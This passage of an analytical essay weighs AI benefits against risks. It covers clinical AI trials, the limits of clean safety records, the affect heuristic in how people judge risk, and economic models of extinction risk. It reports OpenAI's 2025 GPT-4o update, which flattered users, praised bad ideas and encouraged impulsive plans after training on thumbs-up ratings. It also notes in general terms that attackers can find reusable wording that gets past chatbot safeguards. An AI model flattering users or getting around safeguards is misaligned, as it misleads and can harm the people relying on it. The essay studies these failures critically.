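If the loss is real, whether AI does more good than harm depends on how often it is available. Suppose that doctors detect growths in 28% of patients before they start using AI, in 32% when they use it, and in 22% when they work without it after becoming used to it. A hospital that uses AI in every examination gains 4 percentage points. One that uses it in half of them detects growths in 27% of patients on average, slightly fewer than before. The hospital detects more growths than before only if it uses AI in more than 60% of examinations. A trial that only compared examinations with and without AI, among doctors already used to it, would show a benefit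 of 10 points but would not measure the loss.

The Kenyan officers seemed to learn from their assistant instead. Over the course of the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits in which the assistant's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and hardly changed in the other group. The officers may have fared differently from the colonoscopy doctors because AI Consult comments on a decision after the officer has made it, while the colonoscopy software points to the growth before the doctor has found it. But the officers knew that the assistant would check their work, and nobody tested how they did once it was gone, so they may have become more careful rather than more skilled.

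### Chatbots and satisfied users

Chatbots are harder to evaluate than medical software because people use them for so many purposes and a relationship the user enjoys may itself be harmful. The best evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot built for one purpose. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, which Dartmouth College researchers had trained to hold conversations based on established forms of therapy.

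The trial included 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half could use Therabot for four weeks, and the others were on a waiting list. In the Therabot group, depression symptoms fell by an average of 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns about weight and body shape by 19%. All three improved more than in the waiting-list group.

A waiting list is a weak comparison, though, because people with depression often improve when someone pays attention to them. The trial therefore doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, or even that its particular method works. The comparison is still useful in practice, since many people who need therapy can't get any.

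Therabot's safety record is also partly due to its human supervisors. Staff monitored the conversations and contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts. They intervened another 13 times to correct an inappropriate response from the chatbot. The same software would probably be more dangerous if a company released it to a million people without this supervision.

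Most people who confide in a chatbot use a general-purpose one. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants who used it most each day tended to end up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

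The researchers randomised the voice and the topic, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot. People sometimes cite the trial as showing that heavy use makes people lonely, but it cannot show this, because lonely people may talk to the chatbot more. Adjusting for how lonely participants were at the start helps, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and use the chatbot more because of the breakup. There was also no group without a chatbot, so the study cannot show whether the average participant would have been better off without one. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to randomly limit some people's use and not others'.

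A chatbot's developer can see whether users like its answers sooner than it can see whether the chatbot affects their loneliness. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update had done well in the company's usual tests, and a small share of users who tried it before the release seemed to prefer it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The model turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It praised bad ideas and encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

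*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company thought had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. None of the tests it used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy. The ratings accurately showed that people liked the answers, but approval measures only part of the benefit and little of the harm. For example, a person who wants to stop taking necessary medicine may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that congratulates him.

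Patients in Kenya showed a similar pattern. When a doctor judged that an officer had prescribed inappropriate medicines, 7.9% of patients later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% when all the medicines were appropriate. Korom and colleagues think the patients were responding to whether they felt their needs had been met. If Penda had trained its assistant to keep patients from seeking care elsewhere, the assistant might have learned to recommend unnecessary drugs.

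### What a clean record proves

Many of these systems have a record with no serious harm that anyone can trace to them. How much this proves depends on the number of uses. Suppose each use has the same probability p of causing a serious harm, and the uses are independent of one another. The probability of n uses without any harm is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The largest p reasonably compatible with a clean record makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the rate of harm.

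| Uses without harm | Upper limit on the rate | Harms in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

A developer with 30,000 clean uses can therefore rule out a rate much above 1 in 10,000, but not a rate of 1 in 20,000. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. The rule gives the highest rate consistent with the record, which is the figure to compare with a safety limit.

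In the Kenyan trial, reviewers blamed the assistant for no serious harm among the 4,693 patients analysed in the AI group. That result puts the upper limit on the rate of such harm at about 1 in 1,560 patients. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so if every officer had the assistant, it could cause up to about 256 serious harms a year at that rate. The real number is probably much smaller, because the assistant only gives advice. But the upper limit is, if anything, too low, because 52 officers treated all these patients and one officer's bad habits could affect many of them.

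The group that used Therabot in its trial had about 105 people. Even if Therabot seriously harmed none of them, under the rule the trial could not rule out a serious harm rate of nearly 3%, or one user in 35.

#### Rare disasters

The rule gives an upper limit on how often a harm happens, but doesn't account for how bad it is. If the harm is an outbreak that kills 5,000 people, a rate of 1 in 10,000 uses means an average of one death for every two uses. Developers often can't collect a long enough record to rule out such a disaster. If the imaginary vaccine system that saves 100 lives a year ran for ten years without an outbreak, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as 26%. To show that the chance was below the regulator's limit of one in a million, the developer would need about three million years without an outbreak.

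A disaster can also affect many uses at once, so uses can't always be treated as independent. If a million people use a chatbot on the same day, a flaw that affects them all at once has had one day to appear, rather than a million separate chances. The 271 million miles that Waymo's cars have driven provide a lot of evidence about ordinary mistakes at intersections, but very little about an attack on the network that connects the cars.

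Engineers can partly get around this problem by counting more common events that lead to the rare one. A fleet with fewer serious injuries will probably have fewer deaths, since similar crashes cause both. Counting unsafe alerts revealed more about the Kenyan assistant than waiting for a death. This method works only when the disaster has smaller versions, so nobody can use it to estimate the chance of an engineered epidemic from a chatbot's errors in advice about colds.

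#### Changed models

A clean record applies only to the version that was in use. If a system has had 30,000 clean uses, but only the last 2,000 were of its current version, then only those 2,000 count if the update could have changed its behavior. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 670. GPT-4o had been available for almost a year before the sycophantic update, and that experience did not prevent the problem.

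Most updates leave most of a system unchanged, so discarding its whole earlier record is usually too strict, but it is hard to know what has stayed the same. For example, the MASAI trial used version 1.7 of its software, which *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Both versions gave the highest score to about 45% of interval cancers. The update looks like an improvement, but nobody has tested version 2.1 in a trial like MASAI, in which radiologists had to act on the software's scores.

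A system can also go wrong when its surroundings change. Google's software for reading mammograms found more cancers in 115,973 past examinations from the British health service than the first radiologist to read them. When researchers connected the software to 12 working sites, they had to reset the score at which it flagged a possible cancer because the new images differed from the old ones, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They found this out safely because the software was not yet influencing anyone's care.

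#### Deliberate misuse

The rule of three applies only if past uses are a fair sample of future ones. Someone who wants to do harm makes the sample unfair by searching for requests that get past a system's safeguards. Suppose that one request in a million gets past a chatbot's safeguards. There is about a 97% chance that 30,000 ordinary requests will produce no failures. But an attacker who finds the right wording can share it and reuse it, and the safeguards will then fail close to 100% of the time.

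None of the trials in this section included people who wanted to cause harm. A woman having a mammogram has no reason to deceive the software, and the Kenyan officers wanted their patients to get better. Researchers have to study misuse directly, as they did when they tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Developers also pay experts to attack their systems before release. But 30,000 failed attacks do not show that the next one has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, because the next attacker may have learned from them.

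## Why do people take a beneficial technology to be a safe one?

A record of helping people can make a system seem safe, even though it is little evidence about rare disasters or deliberate misuse. Psychologists began studying this inference long before chatbots existed, mostly with hazards such as nuclear power and pesticides. Their best-known explanation is that people judge a technology's risks and benefits from a single overall feeling about it.

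### Useful things are not usually safer

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues argue in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000) that high benefit and high risk tend to go together in the world. Very beneficial activities can be high or low in risk, but societies seldom tolerate an activity that is both dangerous and useless.

Suppose inventors produce 100 technologies, 25 for each combination of high or low benefit and high or low risk. Governments then ban 20 of the 25 that are risky and of little use. Of the technologies left, half of the very useful ones are risky (25 of 50), compared with a sixth of the less useful ones (5 of 30). Someone who knows only that a technology on the market is very useful should therefore think it riskier than average. Finucane and colleagues offer this pattern as a hypothesis rather than a measurement, and it depends on how governments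 screen technologies. If they also banned the very useful technologies that were risky, the pattern would reverse.

People tend to rate an activity or technology as less risky when they see it as more beneficial. They tend to see smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as low in risk and high in benefit. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, found this pattern with two different measures and linked it to a person's overall evaluation of the activity. People who liked an activity tended to rate its benefits high and its risks low.

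Finucane and colleagues call the process behind this the affect heuristic. "Affect" is psychologists' word for a feeling that something is good or bad, and a heuristic is a mental shortcut. They think it works like this:

1. The name of a technology calls up images that carry good or bad feelings.
2. When someone asks how risky the technology is, the person consults those feelings, because that is easier than recalling accidents and estimating probabilities.
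3. When someone asks how beneficial it is, the person consults the same feelings.

The two answers then fit each other, whether or not they fit the facts.

A less emotional process could produce the same ratings. People asked about risk might report the risk left after subtracting the benefit. Someone who thinks a vaccine's side effects are real but trivial compared with the disease might call the vaccine low in risk, meaning that it is worth having. She would be using "safe" in the balancing sense and would not be wrong about the side effects.

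### Judging hazards in a hurry

Time pressure can help distinguish the two explanations. Subtracting benefits from risks takes much more thought than consulting a feeling, so hurrying people should weaken the inverse relation if they subtract and strengthen it if they rely on feeling.

Finucane and colleagues tried this with 54 psychology students in Western Australia. The students rated 23 activities and technologies for their risk and their benefit to Australian society. The researchers randomly assigned 28 of them a limit of 5.2 seconds per rating and let the other 26 take as long as they wanted. The table shows the correlations between the two ratings, on a scale from −1 (a perfect inverse relation) to 1.

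| Correlation between risk and benefit | With a time limit | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Average across the 23 items | −0.37 | −0.12 |
| Alcoholic drinks | −0.71 | 0.07 |
| Chemical plants | −0.62 | −0.10 |
| Mobile phones | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Average within each student's own ratings | −0.45 | −0.33 |

The relation was stronger under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items, as the affect heuristic predicts. But the study was small. The difference was statistically clear for only five items, and the difference in the bottom row was borderline. Students with unlimited time still tended to rate the riskier items as less useful.

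### Reading only about the benefits

In their other experiment, Finucane and colleagues asked 219 students at the University of Oregon to rate nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. The students then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Each group's texts covered only the benefits or only the risks, and described them as either high or low.

One text praised the safety record of nuclear power and described how closely the government regulates it. Students who read it lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of the benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had described no benefits.

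This tendency had many exceptions. A text about risk or benefit moved the matching rating in the intended direction only half the time. When it did, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23% and stayed the same in 31%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain.

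| What the text said | Average change in the rating it did not discuss |
|---|---|
| The benefits are high | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| The benefits are low | Risk fell by 0.14 |
| The risks are high | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| The risks are low | Benefit rose by 0.74 |

The top row is the most direct evidence that people infer safety from benefit. A change of 0.62 on a 10-point scale is modest, but it came from a single paragraph, and most people hear about the benefits of a popular product many times.

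The affect heuristic predicts that perceived risk should have risen in the second row, but it did not. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of a low benefit may not stir much feeling. Or people may know that useless technologies are rarely dangerous, in which case their judgements partly reflect the real relation between benefit and risk.

Efendic and colleagues also stress that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the change. Subtraction could explain the top row too. Suppose a reader thinks nuclear power has a risk of 7 and a benefit of 5, and a text persuades her that the benefit is 7. She still considers an accident just as likely, but if "risky" means "not worth the risk" to her, she will now rate the risk lower. The main evidence against this explanation is therefore the small study of students in a hurry. In the American half of the replication, people in a pleasant mood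 showed a somewhat stronger inverse relation. This suggests that feelings play a part, but the researchers measured mood without changing it.

Under either explanation, people can lower their rating of a technology's risk without learning anything new about that risk. An official who asks the public how risky a technology is may mainly learn how much people like it, or whether they think it is worthwhile.

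### How people rate AI

The same pattern appears in surveys about AI. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues surveyed 1,100 people chosen to resemble the population of Germany. Each person read 15 statements, drawn at random from 71, about what AI might do in the next decade. They rated how likely each was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and how positive or negative overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100% to +100%.

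The average rating was +34.7% for risk, −5.2% for benefit and −19.7% for overall value. Statements that seemed riskier also seemed less useful, with a correlation of −0.52. People who saw more risk in AI generally saw less benefit in it, and this correlation was stronger, at −0.64.

Not all of this is evidence of a mental shortcut, because many of the statements describe outcomes rather than technologies. The statement rated riskiest was that criminals misuse AI, which people can judge both dangerous and undesirable without a heuristic. One of those rated most useful was that AI improves our health, which poses little threat. Chance may also have added to the correlation between people, since someone who happened to get 15 grim statements would rate risk high and benefit low.

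A few statements broke the pattern. People thought AI making valuable works of art would be fairly safe (−11.2% for risk) but nearly the least useful item on the list (−37.6% for benefit). So they can judge risk and benefit separately, at least when a use of AI seems both harmless and pointless.

Ratings of risk and benefit together accounted for about 96% of the differences in overall value between statements, and benefit counted for somewhat more. People might weigh risk against benefit to reach an overall judgment, or, as the affect heuristic holds, they might form the overall judgment first and base their ratings of risk and benefit on it. A survey that collects all the answers at once can't show which came first.

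### Could the inference be sound?

People might have good reasons to link benefit with safety. Someone who has used a navigation app for years without trouble has evidence that it is useful and harmless. A company competent enough to make a product work may also be competent enough to make it safe.

A product's usefulness can be evidence of its safety, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all AI products come from careful companies, and that 80% of these are useful and 90% are safe. Of the products from careless companies, 40% are useful and 60% are safe. Within each group, usefulness and safety are unrelated. A buyer who knows nothing about a product should think it 75% likely to be safe. If it proves useful, it probably came from a careful company, and the chance that it is safe rises to 80%. The inference is valid, but it reduces her doubt by only a fifth, from 25% to 20%. If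 she already knows that the company is careful, learning that the product is useful doesn't change the 90% chance that it is safe.

If experience explained the German results, people who know AI well should see less risk and more benefit. They do, but the relation is weak. Brauner and colleagues asked people how well they understood AI and could use it. The answers had a correlation of −0.175 with perceived risk and 0.274 with perceived benefit. If experience were the only link between perceived risk and perceived benefit, their correlation would be about −0.175 × 0.274, or −0.05, much weaker than the −0.64 that the researchers found. Self-ratings are a crude measure of experience, but even if the true correlations were twice as large, the result would be only −0.19.

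Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, put the same statements to 119 academics who work on AI. The academics saw less risk than the public (19.3% compared with 34.7%) and more benefit (15.3% compared with −5.2%). Their ratings of risk and benefit had a correlation of only −0.30, less than half as strong as among the public. The inverse relation is probably weaker among experts because people who know a subject well have more than a general impression to go on. If the relation came mainly from knowledge of AI, it should have been at least as strong among the academics.

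The comparison is only suggestive. The researchers found the academics through their own contacts and publicly listed email addresses, and most of those they invited did not take part. The academics were also younger than the public sample and nearly four-fifths male, and about half described themselves as less than expert. Knowledge also does not always make AI seem safer. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and others in which people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to think AI was riskier.

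Trust is harder to rule out. General trust in other people did not significantly predict the German ratings, but someone can trust other people without trusting AI companies. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) uses more relevant questions, which 1,099 Americans answered in 2023, about trust in AI itself and trust in the government and AI companies to control it. But one survey can't establish whether trust makes AI seem safer or whether people who like AI come to trust its makers.

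Researchers could test whether people think a beneficial product is safe only because they trust the company's safety record. They would give everyone the same facts about that record but describe the product's benefits to only half of them. If that half thought the product safer than the other half did, trust in the company's record could not be the whole reason.

The texts about nuclear power come close to such a test. The text on benefits said that nuclear power needs no imported oil and could meet growing demand, neither of which affects the chance of an accident. It also said that nuclear plants already produced much of America's electricity, and a reader might reasonably infer that something so widely used can't be very dangerous. Sound inference may therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not most of it.

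### Describing AI by its risks or its benefits

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people worry more about catastrophe but did not reduce their worry about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay that discusses the study, concludes that people who worry about one risk from AI usually worry about others too.

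This counts against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. It is also compatible with the affect heuristic, under which alarm about one risk should spread to others rather than reduce worry about them.

Headlines that change how worried people are may not change which rules they support. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of European survey answers, found that being well informed about AI did not lead directly to support for legal rules. Support depended more on whether people thought existing European rules were adequate, including among people who saw AI mainly as an opportunity. A favourable view of AI therefore need not mean opposition to regulating it.

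The kind of risk matters too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilise them. The risk of human extinction had the least, in every demographic group. A campaign for regulation might therefore do better by emphasising a smaller harm that people can picture, even if its organisers care most about the larger one. However, this finding compares different risks, so it does not show whether talking about benefits would weaken support for regulation.

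Readers notice which side an article takes. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), people read favourable or unfavourable news articles about robots that work alongside factory staff. They rated the favourable articles more positively, and the difference was largest for emotional reactions. These ratings were a check that readers had noticed the slant, so they don't show whether readers thought the robots were less likely to hit someone.

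### What opinion polls ask

The affect heuristic is also a reason to read polls about AI carefully, because many combine risk and benefit in one question. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks, "do you think that AI presents an opportunity or a risk to human society?" Respondents answer on a scale from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk). *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes, asks whether "the benefits outweigh the risks, or the risks outweigh the benefits", also on a seven-point scale.

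These questions are a reasonable way to learn people's overall verdict, but they can't identify someone who thinks AI is both very useful and very dangerous. Suppose Ana expects enormous benefits and a serious chance of disaster, while Ben expects AI to make little difference either way. Both will probably choose 4, even though Ana may want strict regulation and Ben may see no need for it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* partly avoids the problem by using separate questions about whether AI requires regulation and how predictable its consequences are.

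In a survey published in 2021 and described by Brauner and colleagues, Kelley and others asked more than 10,000 people in eight countries how exciting, useful, worrying and futuristic they found AI. Worry was prominent in the United States, Canada and Australia, while people in India, Brazil and Nigeria were more excited. South Koreans stood out for seeing AI as useful. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to opinion in 2026, but it shows that countries can differ in which qualities of AI people notice as well as in whether they approve of it.

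### Reading a statement that mentions both

It is less clear how people react to statements that mention both the benefits and the risks of AI. In the British half of the replication by Efendic and colleagues, one group read about both the risks and the benefits of each technology. The researchers left this group out of their analysis because they were studying how people rated the quality that a text didn't mention, and this group's texts mentioned both.

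AI may also differ from the hazards in these experiments because a model's dangers can be a sign of its abilities, whereas nuclear waste is no sign that a power station generates electricity well. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was so good at breaking into software, a reader could sensibly conclude that it was also an excellent programmer. News of a risk might then make the model seem more beneficial, whereas in the replication such news lowered the perceived benefit by one point. It is unclear which effect is stronger for AI.

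The experiments suggest checking whether a statement gives any evidence about risk apart from the benefits. Suppose the maker of the imaginary vaccine system announces that it saves 100 lives a year and that the company takes safety seriously. The announcement gives no figure for the risk, so readers have to guess, and a good impression of the system will tend to make their guess low. If the announcement also gave the yearly chance of an outbreak and the number of people an outbreak would kill, readers could compare that risk with a limit, however much they admired the vaccines.

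## How can benefits be weighed against catastrophic risks?

Even if the maker of the vaccine system published the yearly chance of an outbreak, someone would have to decide whether 100 lives a year were worth it. Economists usually approach such decisions by expressing the benefit and the risk in the same units. This is much harder when everyone could die, but a few economists and philosophers have tried it for advanced AI.

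### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford University economist Charles Jones asks how long people should run an advanced AI. Each year it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and there is a probability δ that the AI kills everyone. If people switch it off before that happens, they keep the level of consumption they have reached.

To compare growth with death, he needs a value for a year of life. An American's life is typically valued at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years to live, that comes to $250,000 a year, about six times the average yearly consumption of $40,000.

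In general, let u(c) be how good a year of life is for someone with consumption c, where being dead counts as zero. Let u′(c) be how much one more unit of consumption would add. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is then

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Another year of AI costs δ × v(c) and gains g, both as shares of consumption. People should therefore keep the AI running as long as the cost is lower than the gain, and stop when

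v(c) = g/δ.

Suppose g is 10%, five times the usual American growth rate. If δ is 1%, the expected loss from another year is 1% × 6 = 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the year is worth having. If δ is 2%, the loss rises to 12% and exceeds the gain, so people should switch the AI off at once.

Even at a 1% risk they should stop eventually, because richer people have more to lose and get less out of an extra dollar. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on risk aversion (γ), the number economists use to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

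When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. If today's consumption counts as 1, then v(c) = 6 + ln c. This reaches 10 when ln c is 4, so consumption is e⁴, or about 55 times today's level. Getting there takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.01 × 40), or 67%, so people with these preferences should accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

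When γ is 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c, so a year of life is worth 6 today and can never be worth more than 7, however rich people become. Then v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. People should therefore stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Yearly risk (δ) | Years of AI | Consumption compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
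|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 1% | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2% | 0 | the same | 0% |

Jones says his figures for the yearly risk are "completely made up", and he chose a very high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt. According to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, he cautions that none of his results are predictions or recommendations. The model is more useful for identifying which assumptions matter. For example, with logarithmic utility, doubling the yearly risk changes the best plan from 40 years of AI to none.

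### Why longer lives change the answer

In a second model by Jones, people choose between using AI permanently and never using it. The whole risk of extinction comes at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
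| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth justifies only a slightly larger risk than fast growth does. It raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 7, which would justify a risk of one in seven if consumption would otherwise stay at today's level. But people would get richer without AI too, which halves the justifiable risk to 7.1%.

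Unlike extra income, an extra year of life doesn't lose its value as people get richer. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births, and 1% of people die each year, so a steady stream of good years is worth 1/0.02 = 50 years today. If AI halves the death rate, the stream is worth 1/0.015, or about 67 years. Swapping a certain 50 years for a chance of 67 is worthwhile up to a 25% risk of extinction, even if nobody gets any richer.

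This comparison leaves out the option of waiting. A society that waited for a safer AI could still gain longer lives, but later. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay until nobody can reduce the risk any further, and that calculations like his apply from then on. His 29% figure therefore doesn't justify accepting a 29% risk now if a few years of work could cut it to 5%.

### Paying to lower the risk

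In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than America's annual GDP per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP.

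Jones's main example has a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part. Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When he varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. The best amount was zero in a third of the simulations, typically because the risk was small or the spending did little to reduce it.

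These amounts are probably higher than their assumptions justify. The March 2025 draft appears to count only one year's cost for ten years of spending. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of consumption and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the life people will have left after those ten years at about 120 years of consumption, so that reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of consumption.

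When the cost is counted in full, the first dollar of spending in the main example returns about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend is zero. If the risk were 10% instead of 1%, the first dollar would return over four dollars. Heavy spending could still be right, but only if the risk is larger, reducing it is cheaper, or we give some weight to the welfare of future generations. The first few billion dollars of safety research might also do far more good per dollar than Jones assumes.

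### Waiting to find out

People might also delay AI to learn whether it is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new, faster-growing one. The new technology may lead to a disaster, and if it does, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots that turned out to harm learning.

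An invented example shows how the model works. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is the disastrous kind, and that if it is, the disaster has a 10% chance of arriving each year. If the disaster arrives, a sector that has switched has a 50% chance of being stuck. Suppose also that the sector would gain 20 a year from switching but lose 5,000 if it were stuck. Its expected loss from switching is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 50 a year, which is more than the gain of 20, so it should wait.

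Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is the disastrous kind. After about ten and a half years, that chance has fallen from 20% to 8% and the expected loss has fallen to 20 a year, so the sector can switch. A sector that would lose only 1,000 can switch immediately. The best path is therefore to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least harm and speeding up as people grow more confident.

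Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. They assume that the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's power. A short delay also gives up little when the gains will keep growing for a long time. This holds when the damage is large compared with the benefits, so it applies better to a system that can design viruses than to one that sorts photographs.

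In this model, private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. The economists suggest taxes that differ between sectors, or a ban on the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

Their argument for waiting depends on how people learn about harms. In their model, the disaster arrives no sooner if every sector adopts the technology than if only one does, an assumption they make mostly for simplicity. Gans (2024), who also studies how fast to adopt a technology whose harms are uncertain, discusses their argument. If people discover harms mainly by using AI, delaying its use also delays that discovery. This favours faster adoption when people can reverse the mistakes, such as a bad chatbot in a few schools. Using AI is a poor way to learn about the risk of extinction, because people could not reverse it.

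### A risky operation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that life without advanced AI is not safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day. He thinks building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than playing Russian roulette.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise this to about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch increases life expectancy when

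(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be one in three. Nobody has shown that AI can stop ageing, and even the Kenyan trial of a clinical assistant could not establish that patients became healthier.

Since people can also launch it later, Bostrom asks how long they should wait if safety research reduces the risk by a constant proportion each year. The best delay is

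t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk today and r is the rate at which it falls. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (1/40) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. The table applies it to a few cases.

| Risk today | Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | 5% |
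| 20% | 1% | none | 20% |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 3% |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |

Delaying the launch of an AI system makes sense as long as each year of waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the share of people who would die that year but would have survived if the system had been launched. The longest delays make sense when the initial risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because waiting achieves little if progress is very slow and doesn't need to last long if it is rapid.

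Bostrom assumes that people with an average of 40 years left die at a rate of one in 40 a year. This overstates the harm of waiting, because most of their deaths come late. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. At that rate, if the risk of catastrophe falls by 10% a year, people should wait until it is about 6% instead of 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, they would wait years rather than eight months.

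In Bostrom's more complicated models, discounting the future usually lengthens the optimal delay, and a large improvement in the quality of life can shorten it. In one model, safety research speeds up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. It is then often best to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before releasing it fully, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

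*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. One reader in a LessWrong discussion of the paper expected people to cite it anyway as vague support for faster development. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly favouring faster development, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

### What would a year or two be worth?

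In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he gave the slowness of political institutions as one reason for wanting more time. He compared them to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

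Suppose coordination delayed the launch of a very powerful system by two years, and the risk of extinction today is 20%. The table shows how far the risk would have to fall in those two years to make up for the lost benefits, using the formulas of Jones (with γ = 2) and Bostrom.

| Assumptions | Fall needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Jones, 10% growth | none |
| Jones, 10% growth and half the death rate | 0.5 |
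| Bostrom, with today's actual death rate | 1.1 |
| Bostrom, with his own death rate | 4.0 |

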